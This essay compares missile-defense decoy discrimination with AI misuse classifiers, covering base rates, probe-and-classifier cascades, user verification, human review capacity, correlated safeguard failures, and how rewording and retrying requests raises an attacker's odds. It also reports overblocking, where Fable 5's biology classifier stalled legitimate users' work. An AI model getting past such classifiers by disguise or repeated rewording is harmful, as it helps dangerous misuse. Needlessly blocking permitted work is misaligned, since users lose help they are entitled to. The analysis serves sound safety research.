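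Tests can give a lower bound on the distance d, which must be at least as large as a detector's hit rate minus its false-positive rate. HaloGuard 1.0, with the benchmark's labels corrected, caught 96.9% of harmful items and flagged 3.2% of harmless ones, so the distance on that benchmark was at least 0.937. Most of the harmful text in it was evidently easy to tell from the harmless text. But a fixed benchmark can't show how far the distance would shrink if people rewrote their requests in response to the classifier. For warheads and realistic decoys, there are no public test results from which to calculate even a lower bound.

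### What a missile defense can observe

A warhead and a lighter decoy that coast together through space follow practically the same path, because mass has no effect on how they fall. Tracking them more precisely won't reveal which is heavier. A defense has to measure something else, and the National Academies proposed a redesign in 2012 that was meant to do that.

The National Research Council's 2012 review, *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense*, describes combining an X-band radar with an infrared sensor on the interceptor. The radar uses waves about three centimeters long and can pick out fine detail. It can measure each object's length along the line of sight, build a two-dimensional image as the object turns, and detect small wobbles in its spin. The infrared sensor would record how each object's heat changed over time.

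Some of these measurements may reveal an object's mass, which its path does not. An object's wobble depends on how its mass is distributed, and its temperature changes depend partly on how much material there is to warm or cool. An attacker would have to get all of these properties right at once, and keep them right.

The committee therefore wanted the radar and the interceptor's sensor to observe the cloud together, on and off, for more than 100 seconds while the interceptor approached. The kill vehicles now in service first detect the objects only about a minute before impact. The committee also wanted the first interceptor to send its readings back to the ground, so that the defense could look at the result and choose better with the next one. This approach, which engineers call "shoot-look-shoot", means launching the first interceptor before anyone is sure which object is the warhead.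 The National Research Council suspected that reluctance to do so was why the existing system hadn't used it.

The hardware would have included five more X-band radars, based on a model the Army already had, and a heavier kill vehicle with a larger sensor. The older early-warning radars could not tell warheads from decoys because they measure range only to within tens of meters, so two or more objects can appear as one.

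The committee's detailed analysis of how far all this would have increased the distance is in a classified appendix. In public, the committee judged that the design could discriminate adequately in the near term and give a reasonable chance of staying ahead of countermeasures from countries such as North Korea and Iran, but it called the approach "by no means a certain solution". Its co-chair, L. David Montague, was more confident about the engineering. He said in Physics Today's *Experts say improvements are needed in US missile defense system* that all the necessary components were available but nobody had exploited them properly.

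The Union of Concerned Scientists' *National Research Council Report Calls for Expanding Ground-Based Missile Defense* (2012), published the same day as the review, cited the committee's admission that decoys could foil the existing system. It opposed any expansion until someone had shown that the system could cope with them. The two positions are compatible, because the committee thought better observation would probably distinguish warheads from decoys, and the critics wanted to see that demonstrated first.

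Over forty years, American flight tests had recorded how warheads and other objects look to optical sensors. These records could have helped to settle whether warheads and decoys can be told apart, and any estimate of how much they differ would have had to start with them. The National Research Council found the records "lying fallow and unanalyzed", and could find no one at the Missile Defense Agency able to produce or explain the data from two of the main programs. The agency had ended nearly all of its effective analysis of optical signatures several years earlier, apparently to save money.

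The United States has since built a large radar for this purpose, the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, Alaska. It works at a somewhat longer wavelength than the X-band radars in the committee's plan. In June 2025 it tracked a live target representing an intercontinental missile for the first time, according to Hair (2025), *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. An aircraft launched the target over the northern Pacific, and it flew more than 2,000 kilometers past the southern coast of Alaska. The radar passed its data to the midcourse system, which simulated an engagement.

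This was progress on one part of the 2012 proposal. But the agency's announcement mentions no decoys, and a radar can track a target well without being able to tell it from a decoy. The test also didn't include an interceptor whose own sensor could observe the cloud alongside the radar, the combination the committee thought most promising. Longer observation by the interceptor would probably have to wait for the next model, due in 2030 at the earliest.

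### When two users send the same words

With text, harmful and harmless inputs can be identical. If a pharmacologist and a poisoner send the same request, the words don't show which of them means harm. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who send a particular request is dangerous. Even a far more intelligent classifier, working from the text of that request alone, could only conclude that a given sender has a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

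Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons on models before Claude Fable 5. By the time it launched Fable 5, the company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work.

One of its tests concerned a harmless type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained its models for the task, but the strongest of them did better than specialized protein models. The skill is valuable in medicine, and Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

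Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, using a classifier that sent most requests about biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and later to Opus 5. The classifier also rerouted many people's ordinary questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic said it had expected users to be frustrated, but it saw the alternative as delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

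The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain a symptom or help them study for a biology course, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. But Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers gained little.

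It isn't entirely clear what the 85% measures. The August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. If that is correct, and the classifier still blocked every dual-use request it had blocked before, then at least 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic considered safe to answer. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that is correct instead, the figure doesn't show how many of the original fallbacks were mistakes.

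On either reading, the improvement came, as one would expect, on harmless requests whose text differs clearly from that of harmful ones. A question about cholesterol looks very different from a question about modifying a virus, but the first classifier had failed to use that difference. Requests from a legitimate virologist and a malicious one may not differ in their text. Anthropic left those requests blocked and began looking for ways to find out who was asking.

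Anthropic also believes that sophisticated adversaries try to remove whatever difference remains by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. As support, it cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active offensive chemical or biological weapons programs. The assessment is evidence that capable adversaries exist, but Anthropic's announcement describes no case of one trying to deceive the classifier. The claim is still plausible, because a state program would employ trained scientists, who would probably write like other scientists.

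The distance between harmful and harmless inputs can be zero among specialists and still be large overall. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests come from professional biologists, and that every harmful biology request looks just like one of theirs. A classifier that blocks all professional biology then has a hit rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of only 2%. The distance across all traffic is 0.98, but within professional biology it is zero, and the classifier blocks every honest biologist. Fable 5 was somewhat like this at launch. Its safeguards for all subjects together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but people who worked in biology could hardly use it for their jobs.

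Unlike the inputs to an AI misuse classifier, a threat cloud doesn't include a large amount of ordinary traffic. The attacker chose or produced everything in it, and the defense can't raise its average accuracy by counting objects that nobody would mistake for a warhead.

### Judging content instead of intent

If the classifier has to detect bad intentions, identical requests from the pharmacologist and the poisoner belong to different classes. The distance between them is zero, and the classifier can't tell them apart by reading them. But developers can define the harmful class by its content instead. Anthropic's rules list the kinds of biological material that the classifier should block, whoever asks. Identical requests then always belong to the same class, and the distance between the harmful and harmless classes can in principle be 1.

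An AI developer can choose a definition of harmful input that its classifier is able to apply. Missile defense can't do this, because whether an object is a warhead depends on what is inside it. Once the developer has chosen a definition, its main difficulties are practical. The rules may be vague, the training examples may be mislabeled, and a small classifier may not understand a difficult text.

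This choice disadvantages honest specialists, because a classifier can't separate their requests from identical malicious ones. If harm is counted by intent, blocking every request in such a group gives a hit rate and a false-positive rate of 100%, and allowing every request makes both rates zero. Blocking half at random makes both about 50%. The two rates are always equal because the distance is zero. Defining harm by content lets the developer choose whether to block the honest users or allow the malicious ones, but it can't prevent both errors.

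Anthropic chose to block because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it relied on the fallback to reduce the disruption to honest users.

Changing the definition of a harmful input can also make a classifier look more accurate. In September, Anthropic reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives, partly because it had decided to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Some requests that the classifier would once have been right to block were now permitted. That decision may well have been sensible, but the resulting drop in false positives is not evidence that the classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

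### Whether reading the answer works like air drag

Air drag during reentry exposes light decoys that could not be told apart from warheads in space. Running a classifier on the model's answer is partly similar, because it gives a second chance to catch a harmful input that passed the first check.

In both cases the attacker would have to give up something important to pass the second check. A decoy that keeps pace with a warhead in the air has to be much heavier than one that works only in space, and a missile can't carry many heavy decoys. An attacker who uses an AI model can influence the model's answer only through the request, and an answer without the dangerous information would be useless to them.

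Checking a model's answer is also more convenient than waiting for the atmosphere to separate decoys from warheads. The National Research Council put the altitude at which air noticeably slows light decoys at 70 to 100 kilometers. Once a warhead has fallen that low, only an interceptor based nearby can help. An AI company doesn't have to station anything near the user, because every answer comes from computers it controls or rents, and it can check each part before sending it. A slower check delays the answer and annoys the user, but the company can still block the answer.

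The likeness ends with the question of what each check reveals. Drag gives the defense information about mass that the path through space didn't contain. The answer gives a classifier no new information about what the user intends, because the model writes it from the conversation and knows nothing else about the user's purpose. The mathematics confirms this. Let A(y|x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the request x. It is the same for honest and malicious users, since the model receives only x. For a classifier that reads both, the shares of harmful and harmless items that produce the pair x and y are P(x)A(y|x) and Q(x)A(y|x). They differ by

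A(y|x)[P(x) − Q(x)]

For any request, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so adding up the differences over every answer gives P(x) − Q(x). The distance is therefore the same as for the request alone.

Developers still run classifiers on answers because real classifiers fall far short of the theoretical limit. A small classifier may fail to interpret a complicated request, even though the request contains all the necessary information. The main model interprets the request in order to reply, and its answer may make explicit what the request left implicit. Reading the answer therefore brings the classifier closer to the limit, though the limit stays the same. This can help a lot when the developer has defined harm by content, but it doesn't help distinguish the pharmacologist from the poisoner, who get equally useful answers.

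Another difference is that the atmosphere slows a light object whether or not anyone understands why, while a classifier has to identify an answer as dangerous. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so a smaller system has to evaluate work that some experts could not have produced. The classifier can avoid this by blocking whole subjects, such as virology, because it then only has to identify the subject. If developers want to allow safe virology and block the rest, the classifier will have to be much better at interpreting the answers.

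A user's later messages are closer than the model's answer to the atmospheric drag that separates light decoys from heavy warheads, because they come from the user. A follow-up question or a supplied file can provide information that the first request lacked. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default on its most capable models, and gave as one reason that some attacks operate across many requests. This resembles the long observation that the National Academies wanted for missiles, and it has a similar weakness. Longer observation helps only if harmful and harmless users eventually behave differently, and two people doing the same laboratory work may not.

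### Facts about the user

If the text can't show who is asking, a company can ask for evidence from outside the text. The observation to which the limit applies is then x together with what the company knows about the sender. The distance for this pair is at least as large as the distance for the text alone, and it may be far larger.

Suppose that honest and malicious users send identical requests, so the distance for the text is zero. A company checks who they are, and 90% of the honest professionals pass but only 1% of the malicious users do. If it blocks everyone who fails, it stops 99% of the malicious users and 10% of the honest ones. The distance rises from 0 to at least 0.89, even though the classifier hasn't improved. These numbers are invented, but they show why verification could separate honest users from malicious ones when no classifier could do so from the text alone.

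Anthropic says it manually checks users whom it exempts from some classifiers, looking at whether the organization is legitimate, whether it complies with the company's policies and how well it protects its information. At the launch of Fable 5, the company planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. Members could use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. Only a set of US organizations had access to the model then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply to the program for the newest model, released in November, and security teams can apply through a separate program.

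Missile defense and misuse classification differ most in what the defender knows. When an enemy launches a missile, the defense knows who sent it and that the sender means harm, but not which object carries the warhead. An AI company can read every word of an input but doesn't know who sent it. Telling warheads from decoys is therefore a poor model for verifying who a user is. A better military comparison is the transponder on a friendly aircraft, which replies to a coded signal so that its own side won't shoot it down.

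Verification also has the advantage that harmless users want to cooperate. A legitimate toxicologist will fill in forms, name an employer and accept monitoring to use the better model. A defense against decoys can never have this advantage, because decoys belong to the attacker and exist to prevent the defense from sorting them correctly.

But the check is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. An adversary who can't disguise a harmful request may try to get approved, or to use an approved person's account. Anthropic evidently takes the second possibility seriously, since it pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials, among other things. Someone who really works at a respectable institute can also intend harm, and would pass any check of the institute. The state programs that worry Anthropic may be better than a lone criminal at producing convincing paperwork.

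The check would also wrongly exclude some people who have good reasons to ask but few credentials, such as students, independent researchers and scientists at small laboratories abroad. They may send the same prompt as a verified professional and get the weaker model. Both kinds of error would be hard to measure, because a malicious user who has passed the check has every reason to keep behaving like a scientist, and an honest user who can't pass may stop applying.

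## What a flood of look-alikes uses up

A missile defense that can't tell a warhead from its decoys can still try to destroy all of them, but only while it has interceptors left. The decoys therefore only have to be convincing enough to be fired at and numerous enough to use up the interceptors. Whether look-alikes could exhaust a misuse classifier in the same way depends on what the classifier uses up when it responds to one.

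### Why decoys work by number

According to the American Physical Society group, the defense would need to engage every object that could be a warhead. Because interceptors often miss, the US system would fire four or five at each object it couldn't identify, even one that turned out to be a piece of the rocket. At about $70 million per interceptor, that is $280 million to $350 million per object.

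Suppose a defense has 40 interceptors and fires four at each object, so it can cover 10 objects (these numbers are invented). If there is an eleventh object that looks just as much like a warhead, the defense has to leave one object alone or fire fewer interceptors at some of them. If each shot has an independent 50% chance of success, firing two instead of four lowers the chance of destroying an object from about 94% to 75%. Either way, the warhead is more likely to get through, even though the defense never judged it harmless, because false positives use up interceptors that the defense could have fired at the warhead.

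The real system has 44 interceptors. The group concluded that it is "likely to quickly exhaust its inventory of interceptors" if it faces more missiles and better countermeasures than its designers expected. The group based this judgment on the system's design, since the Missile Defense Agency has tested a salvo only once, with two interceptors. The agency also has few spare interceptors to use in tests.

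The Pentagon is buying more interceptors, but slowly and at a much higher price. It estimated that the replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, would cost $18 billion over its lifetime for 21 interceptors to deploy and 10 to test, or more than half a billion dollars each. Novelly (2026) reported in August, in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, that motor problems had delayed the project by 18 months. Each new interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so one launch could go after several objects. The American Physical Society group points out that this doesn't help identify the warhead, though it allows more attempts when identification is poor. For now, the existing interceptors have no backup. A hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes the country's present defense as "a single layer" of them.

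The "shoot-look-shoot" approach that the National Research Council wanted would also save interceptors, because the defense could stop firing once it had destroyed the target. But the Missile Defense Agency has never tested the system in that mode, and the system seems to lack sensors that could reliably confirm that it had destroyed a warhead. The agency has placed infrared detectors on commercial satellites to record the flash of an impact. According to the American Physical Society group, these might distinguish the destruction of a heavy warhead from that of a light balloon, but it is less clear that they could distinguish a warhead from part of a rocket. Even a perfect check would save only the extra shots at each object, because the defense would still have to fire at least once at every convincing decoy until it hit the warhead.

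The number of interceptors a defense needs therefore depends on how well it can tell warheads from decoys. If its sensors ruled out most of the decoys, it could save many more of the same 44 interceptors for real warheads.

### What an automatic block uses up

Classifiers, unlike interceptors, are reusable. Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of catching a particular harmful request. If a thousand other people send harmless look-alikes at the same moment, it might wrongly block them all, which would be a nuisance for those people. But it would still have a 95% chance of catching the harmful request, because it judges each conversation separately.

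The most important difference between the two kinds of flood is that decoys compete with the warhead for the same interceptors, which is how they protect it. Harmless requests can't shield a harmful one this way, because blocking them doesn't leave the classifier with fewer blocks for the harmful one.

Harmless text can still help hide harmful text within a single conversation. This is a disguise, because the classifier reads the harmful material as part of the same item. The remedy is a classifier that understands the conversation better, and being able to block more conversations would not help.

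Checking uses computing power, which costs money. Anthropic says its first Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. A company might therefore hesitate to check everything, or might use a weaker classifier to save money. A later design eliminated most of that increase.

### A cheap check for everyone and a costly one for a few

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which a linear probe monitors every exchange while the main model writes its answer. The probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In an example based on two open models, a probe on the larger one takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running the smaller model as a separate classifier would take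 about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe can't block anything by itself. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a closer check, the developers can set its threshold low and let it flag many harmless exchanges. Anthropic compares this to passing a request to a manager instead of refusing it, as the older system might have done.

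The saving is easy to work out. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the costly check costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the costly one, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + f × c₂

An earlier version in the same paper used a small language model for the first check. This model used about a third as much compute as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the larger classifier on everything, and the first check accounted for more than three-quarters of it. Replacing the small language model with a probe removes nearly all of the first check's compute.

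Anthropic tested the final system in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on December 1, 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally classifies real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. If the probe uses almost no compute, the system needs about 5.5% of the compute required to run the larger classifier on every exchange.

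The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to an earlier design from the same research, in which one classifier read every exchange in full. That design used 50% more computation than the previous generation of safeguards. Compared with that generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software rather than from dividing the work between two checks. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

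The system flagged 0.05% of requests in the December trial. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that the paper reports for its own implementation of the previous design. The more compute-intensive design that read everything in full flagged 0.038%, so the new system flags slightly more requests than the one it replaced, which seems acceptable given how much compute it saves.

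Look-alikes could increase compute use by sending more exchanges to the larger classifier, but the increase is limited. If 5.5% of exchanges account for nearly all of a 1% compute overhead, sending every exchange to the larger classifier would add about 18%. This figure is rough because it combines measurements from two Claude models. It is still less than the first generation of classifiers added to all traffic, even when no one was attacking.

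The arrangement also handles the AI equivalent of traffic decoys, which work only if the defense can't inspect them closely. A poor imitation of a harmful request may trigger the probe, but the larger classifier then examines it more closely, and the user gets an answer if it looks harmless. A missile defense has no cheap, reusable second check to apply to every suspicious object in the last minutes of an attack.

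Closer monitoring can cost much more. OpenAI said in August that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But that monitoring is for models under development, not for screening users' requests as a classifier does.

### What the base rate does to the review queue

Automatic blocks take few resources, but some decisions need a person. A reviewer may have to decide whether to close an account or call the police, or whether several odd requests are part of one plan. If people have to read what the classifier flags, false positives use up their time.

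If 20 of 10 million conversations were harmful, a classifier that caught 95% of them and flagged 0.05% of the rest (the rate from the December trial) would flag 19 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 0.4% of its flags would be correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 264 flagged conversations to find each harmful one.

In general, if b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

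bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

The classifier in the earlier example of 100,000 requests had a false-positive rate of 1%, twenty times this one's, yet about 9% of its flags were correct because harmful items were 500 times as common there. With only two harmful conversations per million, even an excellent classifier fills its queue almost entirely with mistakes. For half of its flags to be correct, this classifier could flag only 19 harmless conversations in 10 million, about 1/260 as many as it does now.

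Suppose the traffic includes 5,000 more harmless conversations that the classifier flags. For illustration, the table is based on a reviewer reading every flag, at six minutes each.

| | Original traffic | With 5,000 more flagged look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations blocked | 19 | 19 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |
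| Share of flags that are correct | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| Time to review every flag | about 500 hours | about 1,000 hours |

The review queue doubles, but the classifier still blocks the same harmful conversations. The extra look-alikes delay whatever the reviewers would do after a block, whereas in a missile defense they would leave fewer shots for the warhead.

Instead of reading every flag, a company can have people check a random sample to measure how often the classifier makes mistakes. But a sample of 500 from the original queue would contain, on average, only about two of the 19 harmful conversations, so sampling is a poor way to find them. Reading the most suspicious flags first, such as those from users who have broken the rules before, would work better. However, this ranking is itself a kind of classifier, and it can't separate harmful from harmless cases if everything the company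 knows about them is the same.

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations will also never see one the classifier missed unless something else leads them to it, such as a flagged attempt by the same user. A long queue makes it less likely that anyone will connect the two in time.

### What companies disclose about human review

Public documents show that people review some flags, but give little information about how many they can handle. OpenAI described its procedures in a report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online services. Trained staff typically reviewed violations that could lead the company to close an account, and a person read any appeal. When classifiers identified a possible image or video of child sexual abuse, a human moderator checked it before OpenAI reported it. Software kept a record of each account's violations, sent warnings, and could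 close an account after repeated misuse. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the company's team "may review flagged content".

Some cases also need specialists, who are harder to hire than general reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases in which a user may be planning violence. The user may never mention a target or a time, so the expert has to judge the risk from indirect evidence.

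OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If a moderator still checks everything of this kind that the classifiers detect, moderators review at least hundreds of cases a day. OpenAI refers far fewer cases to law enforcement. Rijo (2026) reports just over 200 referrals in the third quarter in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, and points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027.

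Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), more than twice the 690,000 it banned in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). Appeals rose by about half, from 35,000 to 52,000. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The company doesn't say how many a person reviewed. At six minutes each, reviewing all 1.45 million cases would take 145,000 hours, or about 145 people working full-time for half a year. A large AI company could afford that. Reviewers' time is limited by how much a company chooses to spend and how quickly it can hire and train people when flags suddenly increase.

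Anthropic reversed 1,700 of the bans in that period, about 3% of those that users appealed and 0.1% of the total. The share of bans that were mistakes could be higher than 0.1%, because some users with a good case may not have appealed and reviewers may have rejected valid appeals.

A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, shows how a wrong decision could survive an appeal. A recruiter for cybersecurity jobs wrote that OpenAI had closed their account for "Cyber Abuse" after they pasted in resumes from people applying for jobs testing companies' defenses. Such resumes would be full of hacking terms. OpenAI rejected the appeal in what looked like a form letter, and the recruiter suspected that nobody had read it. This is one person's account, and the suspicion may be wrong, since OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a person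 reads each appeal. But a rushed reviewer could easily make the same mistake as the classifier.

None of these documents gives the number of reviewers or how many flags they can read in a day. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which accompanies the following year's report, says that human oversight supplements the automated systems, but not how much oversight there is. The European Commission placed ChatGPT under the law's strictest rules in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. By January 2027 OpenAI will have to comply with requirements that include yearly risk assessments and data access for approved researchers, which may produce more evidence. No company has said publicly that human review is a bottleneck, and until somebody publishes staffing figures, the main reason to think it is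 one is the base-rate arithmetic.

### The patience of honest users

False positives also frustrate people whose requests a classifier wrongly blocks, and those people may complain or switch to a competitor. Midcourse missile defense has no equivalent, because everything in the threat cloud comes from the attacker. Firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor but doesn't turn away a legitimate user.

Small differences in the false-positive rate can matter a great deal to someone who uses a model all day. Suppose a person sends 1,000 harmless requests and the classifier's mistakes are independent. At a rate of 0.38%, the person should expect about four mistaken blocks, with a 98% chance of at least one. At 0.05%, the chance of at least one is 39%. In practice the mistakes aren't spread evenly, so most people may never see one, while a chemist or a security engineer sees them every week.

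False-positive rates also add up across classifiers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company can run several classifiers at once, each for a particular type of harm. Ten classifiers that each flagged 0.05% of harmless requests could together flag up to 0.5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its 0.05% doesn't measure how often users run into safeguards of all kinds.

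Users may object to how a company handles a flag as well as to the flag. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after a backlash over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the model would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests because of national security concerns. A weaker answer is more acceptable to someone who knows it is weaker and can look for help elsewhere. A notice therefore preserves some of users' patience without changing what the classifier blocks.

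An attacker who sends harmless look-alikes doesn't directly use up honest users' patience, because the refusals go to the attacker. Honest users notice only if the company reacts by making the classifier stricter for everyone. Even then, the damage isn't necessarily permanent, unlike the loss of an interceptor to a decoy. Anthropic's revision of its biology safeguards in August cut fallbacks by about 85% and gave many users back the answers they had been missing.

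Look-alikes use up reviewers' time and users' patience, both of which are limited and have to be shared across all of a company's traffic. They also use computing power, but the extra amount is small and a company can buy more. Automatic blocks don't run out. When interceptors run out, a warhead can get through within minutes, but a shortage of reviewers' time or users' patience does damage more slowly. For instance, an account that should have been closed might stay open for another month, or a company might loosen a classifier to satisfy its customers and let through a harmful request that it used to block.

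## How many misses the harm requires

Running out of interceptors is so dangerous because one nuclear explosion over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble, according to the American Physical Society group. The group writes that a defense against such weapons gives "decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect". A misuse classifier can often work with a much lower hit rate, because one forbidden answer is seldom enough for anyone to cause a catastrophe. How much lower depends on the kind of harm and who is asking.

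### One warhead is enough

Iran's two missile attacks on Israel in 2024 show that how well a defense must perform depends on what gets through. Fetter and Wright (2025) estimate in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* that the defenders stopped 80% to 85% of the ballistic missiles they engaged. Lamb and Grego put the figure slightly lower, and Israel has not released detailed data. In April, nine or ten missiles got through and did little damage. Their conventional warheads could wreck a concrete building only within 10 to 20 meters, and Iran had aimed most of them at air bases. In October, at least 32 missiles hit the Nevatim air base, which stayed open.

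At the same hit rate, the nine or ten missiles could have killed or injured half of Israel's population if they had carried Hiroshima-sized nuclear weapons.

Suppose a defense destroys each warhead independently with probability K. Its chance of stopping all W warheads in an attack is

Kᵂ

A defense with an 85% chance of stopping each missile has only about a 20% chance of stopping all of ten missiles. Fetter and Wright calculate that it would need a 99% chance of stopping each one to reduce to 10% the chance that any gets through. Against 50 missiles, it would need 99.8%.

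Official targets have been less strict than this. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, reports that the planned US system was supposed to give 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack's warheads. For 20 warheads, that means 95% confidence that no more than one gets through. Wilkening calculated that a defense meeting this target would have only about a two-in-three chance of stopping all 20.

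A defense that stops 85% of missiles on average could still save many people, which is the kind of benefit Peters has in mind when defending imperfect systems. A government needs a near-perfect defense if it wants to rely on it and stop worrying about the missiles, but a less reliable defense can be worth having.

The fear of a single miss also makes decoys more effective. A warhead that the defense mistakes for a decoy "gets a free ride", as Wilkening puts it, so the defense has to set its threshold low and treat anything doubtful as a warhead. If there are W warheads and D decoys, and the defense has a hit rate H and a false-positive rate F, the number of objects it has to shoot at is on average

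HW + FD

Suppose an attack includes one warhead and 20 decoys; the error rates here are invented. A defense that accepts a 10% chance of overlooking the warhead might mistake 10% of the decoys for warheads, leaving about three objects to shoot at. A defense that accepts only a 1% chance might mistake half of the decoys for warheads, leaving about 11. An AI company that can tolerate some misses doesn't have to make its classifier that sensitive.

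### Repeated chances and shared causes

Firing several interceptors at the same object makes up for their unreliability only if they fail for separate reasons. If four independent shots each have a 50% chance of hitting, all four miss about 6% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that some shared cause defeats every shot, the chance that every shot misses rises to 25%, and firing 20 interceptors would lower it only to 20%.

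Mistaking the warhead for a decoy is one such cause, and it limits how much the extra layers Soofer proposes would help. Wilkening lists it among the "common mode failures", along with failing to track the target.

Interceptors have shared hardware faults too, and some of these were hard to notice. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, describes a January 2010 test that failed because someone had left out a lockwire when building the kill vehicle. When the agency ran a nearly identical test later, vibrations from the thrusters upset the guidance system. This was a design fault that would have affected every kill vehicle of that type, and the missing lockwire had hidden it in the first test. A battery problem common to all the interceptors then in service was found only in 2013, in a test under more demanding conditions.

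AI developers rely on the same arithmetic when they combine several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates it with a safety technique that fails 1% of the time. Five such techniques would all fail together only once in ten billion times, provided that their failures are independent. If they are not, the calculation needs another term. For two safeguards that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same harmful requests, the share that gets past both is

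m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each safeguard misses 10%, the two together miss 1% when ρ is 0 but 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. The second safeguard still helps, though much less than a developer who assumed independence would expect.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around two older open models and found that they did not fail independently. Wherever the data were precise enough for a comparison, multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates underestimated how much got through all seven. The same method predicted that the seven would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but they refused 83%. Much of the overlap in misses arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards. The numbers probably don't apply to current commercial systems,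 but they are a good reason not to multiply separately measured miss rates.

### When the attacker needs many answers

A nuclear attacker needs to get only one missile through, while someone who needs an AI model's help at every stage of a long project has to fool the classifier many times. This gives the defender against AI misuse an advantage that missile defense lacks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) depends heavily on this advantage. AI Safety Level 3 is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After consulting outside experts, Anthropic expected that such people would need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks or months. It aimed to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths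 to harm, and rejected the idea that its safeguards had to be 100% effective.

Suppose a project needs ten answers, and each harmful request independently has a 30% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that all ten get past is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. A missile defense that missed 30% of warheads would be nearly useless, yet a classifier with the same miss rate would almost always stop this project.

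That calculation assumes only one try at each answer. A warhead flies once, but a user can reword a request and send it again. If the tries are also independent, repeating them can greatly raise the user's chance of getting every answer.

| Tries at each answer | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 75% |

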